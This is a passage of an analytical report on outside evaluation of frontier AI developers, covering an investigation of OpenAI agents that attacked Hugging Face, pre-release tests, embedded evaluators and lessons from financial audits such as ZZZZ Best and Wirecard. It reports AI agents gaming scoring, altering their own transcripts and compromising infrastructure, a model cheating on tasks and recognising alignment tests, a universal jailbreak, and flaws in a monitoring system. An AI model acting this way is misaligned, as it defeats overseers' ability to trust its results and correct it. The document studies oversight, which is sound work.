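Critics objected most strongly to the scope. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. His view carries some weight because Greenblatt, one of the investigators, is his colleague, which gave him little obvious reason to belittle the work.

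Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, said that protecting intellectual property was no excuse for limited access. She noted that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. In November, when OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the earlier investigation incomplete, citing the six days on site and the heavy use of AI analysis.

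OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers into its offices and supported the publication of their report, and called the collaboration an important precedent. The researchers largely agreed. They praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly during a busy period, and said that the broader datasets had greatly improved the report. OpenAI also deserves credit for repeating their test of the transcripts and for providing more data when the result showed that its first selection had missed most of the activity.

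The team also reached a conclusion that differed from OpenAI's public account, so it evidently did not just repeat what the company had told it. OpenAI's July disclosure had suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's August report still gives more prominence to the search for solutions.

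The investigators were free to choose their methods and got better evidence as they pressed for it. They had much less control over the questions and dates and could not publish non-public details without OpenAI's approval. The investigation therefore provides fairly strong evidence about how the agents behaved during one week in July, but very little about how well OpenAI managed the risk.

OpenAI had no legal duty to admit METR or Redwood, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only between the first and second visits. In the United States, even reporting such an incident was voluntary, according to Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who wants to make it mandatory. If OpenAI had refused to let the researchers in, the public would have had only the two companies' accounts.

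## Pre-release tests and evaluators working inside the laboratories

Outsiders rarely get to investigate an incident as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. More often they test a model shortly before its release, and since summer 2026 a few have worked inside the laboratories. Almost all of these outsiders are voluntary evaluators or government institutes, and both need the developer's consent.

### Who tests, and who pays

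Developers run most of the tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so, roughly two per system card, involved someone outside the developer.

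These numbers don't measure the quality of the evaluations, and developers choose which ones to cite. The public could learn more from one outside test with a month of deep access than from twenty short internal ones. But the same few outside evaluators appear in the system cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports most of this work, and the funding is more concentrated than chance would explain. If two evaluators share a funder, their opinions may not be fully independent. The mapping covers only ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be others.

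Government institutes also depend on each other. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of control over an evaluation. "Design authority" is control over what to test and how to score it, and "infrastructure authority" is control over the computers, data, money and model access. They examined who held each kind in three joint tests that an international network of ten government institutes ran between November 2024 and July 2025.

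In all three tests, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the second, Singapore ran every test in ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya's institute labelled and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. Kenya had a larger role in the third, which tested AI agents. It wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran them itself. There is also no record of Canada running any models, so the division was not simply between rich and poor countries. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether the Kenyan or Canadian institute had chosen its role.

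The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran models in the test of agents but had no substantial part in designing it. A year later it gained the power to demand a developer's weights, but it will need to design its own tests to make good use of them.

The scoring software for the agent test was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but the lead institutes controlled the scoring. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this arrangement caused the errors.

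Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, mostly academic. Teams that designed their own tests but did not fully control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. For example, an African research community used free credits from OpenAI to test models by OpenAI and Anthropic on its own benchmark, Uhura. It could test only what the commercial APIs exposed, and had no documented right to renew the credits for the next model. Only two teams had high independence, and they controlled both the test design and the infrastructure. The link between control and independence is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. None of the benchmarking projects had documented access to a model before its release, so their evidence came too late to affect the release decision.

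### Government institutes before release

UK AISI lists three occasions for testing a model. The first is when a model outperforms the best previous one on general benchmarks, whether during training or after release. The second is a significant change to a released system, such as the addition of web search or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. The third is an advance elsewhere, such as new agent software or a new way around safeguards, that may let users do more with an existing model.

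While a model is still in training, only the developer knows its test scores, so UK AISI depends on the developer to tell it that the model exists and to provide a copy of it or a connection to it. UK AISI also has to negotiate how long it can test the model and whether it gets a version without safeguards. The same is true of CAISI in the United States.

The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, tried to share testing work with a private company. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an agreement to develop tests together, which Scale would then offer to developers. Developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute. The arrangement would save the government from building all the infrastructure itself, but voluntary sharing could give it too favourable a picture. If ten developers took the test and the three with the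 worst results kept them private, the institute would see only the seven best results.

An institute with good access can still underestimate a model if its computing budget is too small. OpenAI cites an evaluation in which UK AISI had models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. If the institute had run out of credits at 10 million tokens, it would have reported weaker performance, and nothing in the transcripts would have looked wrong. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound.

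UK AISI also tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly with OpenAI's own questions and software. Its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a single attack pattern that got the model to give forbidden hacking help on every malicious question OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept applying the pattern even after the model blocked a request.

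Using questions borrowed from OpenAI was not much of a problem here because the attack succeeded, and nobody would suspect OpenAI of choosing questions to make its own safeguards look bad. If the attack had failed, readers would have had more reason to ask whether other questions might have got past the safeguards.

OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of a model's capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, and advises them on getting the best performance. This should make them less likely to underestimate a model, as ARC Prize probably did when it tested GPT-6 Astra with its Standard harness.

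### What evaluators learn from a model's reasoning

Two private evaluations that OpenAI describes show how much reviewing the transcripts can change a result. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. METR's staff then found that the model had cheated on some tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. When they counted only successes achieved without cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

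Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it understood that a high score might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these cases its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in a control condition. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed these signs, which raise the possibility that the model answered correctly because it recognised that it was being tested.

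OpenAI says METR and Apollo have had access to such reasoning in its evaluations since GPT-5.

### Questions that only the developer can answer

Transcripts do not show how the developer trained the model. An evaluator who finds only harmless reasoning in them would want to know, for example, whether training rewarded the model for writing reasoning that looks harmless.

When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. METR had also used an AI to review the reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

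How much such answers are worth depends on how often the developer would admit to a problem. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that something in the training makes its results misleading. If the developer would disclose 70% of such problems, and never reports a problem that doesn't exist, a reassuring answer reduces the chance to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3%

If the developer would disclose none of them, the chance remains 10%. A checklist is therefore most useful against oversights, because it makes the developer's staff look for problems they might not have thought to mention. It also produces written answers that someone could later prove false. A regulator able to punish false answers could rely on those answers more than METR could.

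For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR used non-public evidence from four developers, who approved the release of that evidence. This gave the developers some control over which facts readers could use to check METR's conclusions. Even a developer that cannot change a conclusion may be able to keep the best evidence for it out of the report.

Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to run, but outsiders can still review them. When OpenAI asked outsiders to review its hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss, it spent several weeks sharing transcripts and details of its methods with them and collecting their recommendations. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can see where the reviewers disagreed with OpenAI, which a simple statement of approval would not have shown.

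OpenAI hopes to use such reviews in other cases where outsiders lack the infrastructure. The reviews are good for finding weak methods and missing experiments, but a reviewer cannot easily tell whether the developer left out an experiment that went badly. It would help if reviewers could choose a few runs at random and watch the developer repeat them.

### Moving inside

Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It wants outsiders to examine intermediate checkpoints, training transcripts, reward signals and the developer's response to any warning signs. Apollo has an interest in this idea because it intends to offer such assessments, but the developer holds the evidence they require, and API access to the finished model would not provide it.

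The first of three recent arrangements was a pilot at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026 and partly overlapped with the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, though the researchers had not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, so their findings were partly out of date when they published a summary on 22 October.

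Anthropic announced the second arrangement on 18 September, six days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators. It chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, talk directly to staff, and be able to report incidents. Many details were still undecided at the time. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic will also work with other evaluators, and Accenture with other developers.

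On 16 November, OpenAI announced the third, a set of agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a detailed commentary, quotes many of the terms:

- Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will check four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would give it away.
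- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns.
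- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The table compares the main terms.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July–August) | Accenture at Anthropic (announced September) | Four assessors at OpenAI (announced November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal code and documentation | "Comparable to an employee's" | Varies; may include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems |
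| Escort and devices | Escorted on site; OpenAI's devices, which never left the building | Details still open in September | A secure environment on site |
| Choice of evaluators | One researcher from each organisation | Faculty leads the work | OpenAI approves each team member in many cases |
| Staff they can speak to | Some technical staff | Employees, directly | Pre-approved staff for Apollo and Transluce |
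| Funding | METR says it takes none from AI companies | Anthropic pays Accenture directly | METR says it takes none from AI companies; OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers all assessors compensation |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove sensitive information from a summary | No agreed standard for reporting | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
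| Disclosure of redactions | Not without OpenAI's agreement | No agreed standard for reporting | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic has promised the broadest access, but OpenAI has described more of its restrictions. Anthropic had not yet settled the details that could limit Accenture's access, so it is too early to conclude that Accenture will be freer than Apollo.

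### The dispute over employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers said the November agreements fell far short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said evaluators need to talk to staff because employees can tell them what they are missing. OpenAI keeps a list of people Apollo may speak to. If anyone else contacts the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

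Mother Jones reports that Apollo's terms also let OpenAI withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. The magazine concludes that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors could investigate, or set different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the magazine criticises come from the companies' own announcements.

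In an October proposal for such assessments, METR had said that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for changing the scope and resolving disputes.

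Developers reasonably worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals, because an evaluator who visits several companies might learn how each trains its models. Escorts and company devices stop evaluators from carrying files out, but evaluators can still remember what they read. Cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's protocols include, can help with that.

Such security measures probably do little to reduce the examiner's independence. An escorted researcher using OpenAI's laptop can still decide what to look for, although employees may be less frank with an escort in the room. The list of approved staff and OpenAI's choice of checkpoints are more serious restrictions because they affect which problems the examiner hears about. Access to Slack would help, but it would also expose much private and commercially sensitive conversation unrelated to safety. As a compromise, evaluators could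 search the channels of the teams they are examining, using search terms they choose themselves.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as voluntary work with credible partners, but thought they did not fulfil Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI had linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning the promise.

### What evaluators may publish

After the pilot, OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to this and to a rule against revealing redactions on their own. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

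Apollo has negotiated better terms. It plans to publish two reports that describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

The terms are stricter for what employees tell Apollo. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

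This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, since a single engineer may have misunderstood what happened. It also lets readers know that something is missing. But by asking for confirmation, Apollo may reveal which employee spoke to it, especially if only three people knew about the monitor.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, which is one of seven principles for assessors that it announced in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The case for delaying publication is strong when a report describes a flaw that attackers, or the company's own agents, could exploit, but weaker when it describes managers ignoring a warning, because publishing that would not help an attacker. A fixed time limit, like the one the EU's Code of Practice sets for tests after release, would make it harder to use repairs as an excuse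 for delay.

OpenAI's published contract excerpts from 2025 classify the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an evaluator might need permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts results from the publicly available version of a model when they appear in noncommercial research. A researcher under that agreement could therefore repeat a test on the released model and publish the result, but customers would already be using the model by then.

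*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes some common principles for reporting, which it says would make results easier to compare. It acknowledges that disclosure will vary because developers, private evaluators and governments have different roles and interests.

### Money and commercial ties

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions, which are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment depends on its findings.

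The second condition could be difficult for Accenture to meet, because it makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If it earned a lot from installing Anthropic's models for clients, a damaging evaluation could hurt its sales. Anthropic presents Accenture's experience with customers as an advantage, and it may well be one, because Accenture knows how companies use these models. Readers would need to know how much other business the two companies do together to judge how serious any conflict is.

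Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from a common pool or from governments. The reform in Gujarat, which included paying pollution auditors from a central fund, lends this view some support. Accenture's investment also gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it would need their business to earn the money back.

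Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire cares about remaining separate from OpenAI. But OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work, which Mowshowitz compares to that of an ordinary contractor. If Goodfire later assessed a model it had helped to debug, it would partly be judging its own work.

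Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation concerned. This prevents a researcher with shares in a developer from testing that developer's models, but it does not address Apollo's need for future access to models.

METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. In September, it was in talks with Anthropic about taking part in embedded evaluation at METR's own expense. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has also used free API credits from developers, which reduce its costs.

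It is still unclear who should pay for these evaluations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). For now, the companies that profit from AI are writing many of the rules for how they are examined.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a laboratory also depend on employees' willingness to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

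Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's researchers. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

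Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied it. Wang said the dismissals showed the remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. It denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It agreed with the researchers that it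 should remain possible to monitor models, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further.

Both sides could be partly right, because someone whose job is to talk to METR may still pass on something he should have kept secret. But OpenAI has published no evidence of what the three did, and they say it never told them in detail, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair.

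Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR, but OpenAI announced its new agreement with METR about five weeks later. The dismissals may still have affected the people who remained. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is a second-hand account from someone in a dispute with the company, but it would not be surprising if employees had become more cautious after OpenAI's main contact with METR lost his job.

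A list of approved staff could make the people on it more willing to talk, because they know they have permission. Those not on it may feel less safe talking than before. If one of them noticed a serious problem and contacted Apollo, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before it could discuss the problem properly with the employee. A regulator with a confidential reporting channel could hear from that employee without telling the company.

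## Financial auditors who rely on the client's systems

Financial auditors have worked inside the organisations they examine for much longer than AI evaluators have. An auditor reads the client's ledgers, uses reports from the client's software, questions the client's staff and receives its fee from the client. Auditors are private firms, not regulators, but the law requires listed companies to have an audit, and auditing standards are binding. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes those standards and inspects the firms' work.

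### Rules for evidence that comes from the client

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, ranks evidence by where it comes from. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained through someone else, and originals are better than copies. More evidence of the same type does not make up for poor quality.

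An auditor may use information that the company produced, but must test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over it. For example, a company might require a second person's approval before anyone can delete an invoice. For an AI developer, the controls would include automatic logging of every run and limits on who can edit the logs. At OpenAI, where agents had altered their own transcripts, an auditor could not have relied on the controls and would have had to test the records directly.

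The PCAOB recently added a rule about electronic information that a company receives from outsiders and passes on to its auditor, such as a customer's purchase order. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then either test the information for changes or test the company's controls over changes. CAQ (2025), an audit industry body, asked for clarification in July 2025, and the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) followed in September. Under it, inspectors will not object if an auditor skips the separate test after concluding that there is at most a remote chance of a change that makes the information unreliable. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies it will first cover the 2026 accounts. It is too early to say how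 well it works.

The same rule would be useful when an AI developer forwards a cloud company's usage records to an examiner. The records come from outside, but the developer could have changed them before forwarding them.

Under AS 1105, auditors also cannot conclude that a control works just by asking the company's staff. By that standard, OpenAI's statement to METR that the transcripts were unredacted would need further checks. When auditors rely on a specialist who works for the company, such as a geologist who estimates an oil company's reserves, they have to assess the specialist's skill and ties to the company, test the data, and judge whether the methods and assumptions are reasonable. The more easily the company can influence the specialist, the more evidence the auditors need. These rules do not cover specialists in information technology, but the same approach would suit a case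 where a developer's engineer blames a low virology score on a faulty harness.

An auditor who watches employees count stock learns only what happened at that moment, and the employees may count more carefully because they are being watched. The developer's staff may likewise behave differently in front of an AI examiner, and so may the model if it detects that it is being tested.

### A list of unpaid invoices

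Suppose a manufacturer's software produces a list of 4,000 unpaid invoices totaling $20 million, and the auditor wants to know whether customers owe that much.

The auditor can start with the query that produced the list. If an employee set the wrong end date, the list may include sales from the following year. If the query left out refunds, the total will be too high. The auditor can read the settings and run the query again.

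Next, the auditor adds up the amounts and compares the total with the company's accounts. If the list comes to $19.2 million and the accounts show $20 million, something is missing or wrong.

The auditor then samples in both directions. It might pick 60 invoices from the list and look for signed delivery notes, which would reveal invented sales, then pick 60 delivery notes from the warehouse and look for the matching invoices, which would reveal missing ones. It needs both samples because a sample from the list can't include missing invoices, and invented sales have no genuine delivery notes to sample. It should pick the items at random, because AS 1105 does not allow it to extend results from hand-picked items to the rest of the list.

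All these records still belong to the manufacturer, so the auditor also writes to customers. The PCAOB's confirmation standard, *AS 2310*, requires the auditor to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies itself, so that the company has little chance to intercept or alter them. A form that asks the customer to fill in the amount may be more reliable than one that asks the customer to agree with a figure, although fewer customers may reply. A response from an unexpected address is a warning sign. If a customer does not respond, the auditor can look for later payments or shipping documents.

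The auditor may exchange the messages through an electronic service, but not if the company could override the service's protections against tampering. Applied literally to AI, this rule would exclude most examinations through an API, because the developer's servers carry every question and answer.

The other checks are easier to adapt to a set of model transcripts.

| Check | Equivalent for transcripts | What it can miss |
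|---|---|---|
| Query | Read the search that selected the transcripts and watch an engineer rerun it | Runs stored where the search does not look |
| Totals | Compare the number of runs and tokens with server or billing records | Runs missing from both, since the developer keeps both |
| Sample from the list | Pick transcripts at random and look for the same actions in server logs | Matching changes to the transcript and the log |
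| Sample from other records | Pick log entries or messages at random and look for their transcripts | Activity that left no log |
| Confirmation | Usually nobody outside to ask | Any error that all the developer's records share |

The METR and Redwood investigators at OpenAI used the fourth check when they traced random messages back to transcripts. Tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes to a record, would help with the third check.

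Auditors can ask a client's customers to confirm what they owe, because customers keep their own records and have a reason to object if the client overstates the debt. Examiners of AI models have no good substitute for this check. A model keeps no records of its own, and if an examiner asked it whether a transcript was genuine, the answer would come from the same servers as the transcript.

People outside the developer have information that could help check a few kinds of record. Businesses that use a released model may have kept copies of their own requests, so an examiner could ask them for a sample and look for those requests in the developer's logs. A victim of an attack, such as Hugging Face, has its own records. A cloud company could confirm how many hours a developer's jobs ran, but probably not what the model did in that time. Some cloud companies have also invested in the developers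 they host, and AS 2310 requires auditors to consider whether a confirming party is biased. None of this would help much with an internal test of an unreleased model on the developer's own machines.

### The staged building at ZZZZ Best

ZZZZ Best was a Californian carpet-cleaning company that claimed to earn most of its money by repairing buildings after fires and floods, but the repair contracts did not exist. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best Internal Probe Turns Up ‘Questions’ on Financial Statements*, this work made up 89% of its reported revenue of $33.3 million in the nine months to January 1987.

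ZZZZ Best's first auditor, George Greenspan, sought outside confirmation of its contracts from Interstate Appraisal Services, which had supposedly awarded them. But Clikeman explains that accomplices of ZZZZ Best's founder, Barry Minkow, controlled both that company and another whose documents Greenspan reviewed. Greenspan never visited a site. He later told Congress that at least six sources had satisfied him that the jobs existed.

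The next auditor, the large firm Ernst & Whinney, insisted on visits. Auditing Cases' *ZZZZ Best Company, Inc*, a textbook case that reproduces exhibits from the congressional hearings, describes a tour of a Sacramento building by the partner in charge, Larry Gray, in November 1986. He saw signs naming ZZZZ Best as the contractor and met a guard who was expecting him. His guides told him a water tank on the roof had flooded much of the building. When he noticed unfinished work on some floors, they said it was the tenants' responsibility, and he recorded this in his memo.

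Minkow's employees had found a building under construction, posed as leasing agents to borrow the keys for a weekend, put up the signs and paid the guard. The property manager who showed Gray around represented another of Minkow's front companies. The building had never been damaged. Gray had gone to Sacramento alone a few weeks earlier to look for the site, and the conspirators happened to choose the building he had identified, so his own search seemed to confirm the story.

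A call to the building's owner would probably have exposed the fraud. But before the tour, Gray had signed a letter promising that his firm would not call the owner, the insurers or the contractors, and that he would not bring colleagues or tell them where the building was. The letter did not clearly stop him from looking up the building permit, which would probably have shown ordinary construction instead of flood repairs. He told Congress that such checks were unnecessary because he had seen the client's paperwork.

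The Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best's Accountants Cited for Laxity* (1988) quotes Gray defending his judgment: "what I saw then made sense at that time". His firm said that it, like the bankers and investors, was the victim of a well-organised fraud. Lawmakers thought the site visits should have alerted the firm to the fraud. They also showed a video of Minkow giving Gray a trophy at a company dinner, which made Gray look less independent.

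The terms that AI developers now offer embedded evaluators are much less restrictive than those in Gray's letter, and nothing suggests that a developer has staged a visit. But an evaluator who sees a monitoring system at an agreed time, with a company guide, needs some way to confirm what they saw by asking people the guide did not choose.

A company's records can be very convincing when they contradict what the company says, and at ZZZZ Best they provided the decisive evidence. An informant had told Ernst & Whinney about the fraud but withdrew the allegation after Minkow bribed him. Minkow claimed not to know the man, but the auditors then found cheques that Minkow had written to him, and they resigned in June 1987.

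The allegations took another 45 days to become public, because ZZZZ Best and the auditors each waited as long as the rules allowed before filing their statements. Meanwhile, ZZZZ Best borrowed more money, including $1 million from a friend of Minkow's, and the lenders never got it back. The regulator later shortened the time limits. The EU's Code of Practice lets an AI developer delay some outside findings for almost as long.

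### The bank balances at Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, became insolvent in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist. EY had audited the company for about a decade.

From 2016 to 2018, Wirecard claimed that a trustee in Singapore held large sums for it at OCBC, a local bank. According to *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, EY saw documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard but did not ask the bank.

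*2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard* (Alkhatib, 2025) gives the prosecution's account of an exchange between Wirecard's auditor, EY, and a trustee. On 23 February 2016, EY wrote directly to R. Shanmugaratnam, the director of the trustee company Citadelle, asking him to confirm the balances. In March, Wirecard's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, sent him draft wording. Shanmugaratnam copied it onto Citadelle's letterhead and emailed three letters to EY on 29 March. EY sent the request and received the response itself, as a confirmation requires, but Wirecard had written the response.

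Over two years, Shanmugaratnam issued 13 false letters covering nearly €1.1 billion. The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) reports that a court sentenced him to ten years in prison and James O'Sullivan, a business partner of Marsalek's, to six and a half years.

A second company also confirmed balances it did not hold. According to the Singapore Police Force (2024), its director signed seven letters without checking the bank account. Shanmugaratnam had also prepared those letters, so the two companies were not independent sources.

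EY came close to discovering the fraud. The Irish Times (2023) reports that Shanmugaratnam's first written answer in 2016 alarmed Wirecard's managers, who hurried to find an explanation. He then assured EY that he did hold the cash. AS 1105, which did not govern this German audit, requires auditors to resolve conflicting evidence. Asking the trustee again was a weak way to do that.

Asking OCBC would have been much better. A person briefed on the details told the Financial Times that Wirecard had no relationship with the bank and the trustee had no escrow account there. A senior auditor at another firm called confirming bank balances "equivalent to day-one training at audit school". Hansrudi Lenz, a German accounting professor, said professional guidelines required auditors to fully control confirmations.

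EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee, and that even the most robust audit might miss such an elaborate fraud. But those laws would not obviously have stopped the trustee from logging in to the account while an auditor watched, and AS 2310 lists viewing an account on the bank's secure website as an alternative to a letter. In June 2020, two Philippine banks where the money had supposedly been moved told EY that the paperwork was false and the accounts did not exist, and Wirecard collapsed the same month.

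Germany's audit regulator found EY's work on Wirecard at least negligent and in some cases grossly negligent, but did not establish criminal intent, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times (The Irish Times, 2024). A special investigator for the German parliament found that, in the 2018 audit, EY had apparently verified revenue from Asia only indirectly, through confirmations from the trustee and Wirecard's partners. The data EY used was not detailed enough to check individual transactions (The Irish Times, *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*).

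An AI examiner could make the same mistake with a security company's letter vouching for a developer's logs. The examiner would need to know whether the security company had examined the logs or merely repeated what the developer had told it. It would also need to get the security company's contact details independently of the developer. Fortune (2020) reports that in the 2003 fraud at Parmalat, an Italian company, the client gave its auditors a confirmation address that belonged to one of its own lawyers.

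### How often auditors fail to test the client's data

Inspections show that auditors also make more ordinary mistakes. *PCAOB Wants Greater Auditor Scrutiny of Company-Produced Information* (2024) reports that 17% of the deficiencies the PCAOB found in its 2021 and 2022 inspections involved too little testing of company-produced or other data, or of the controls over it. The PCAOB also found that some auditors did not keep proper control of confirmations, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2023).

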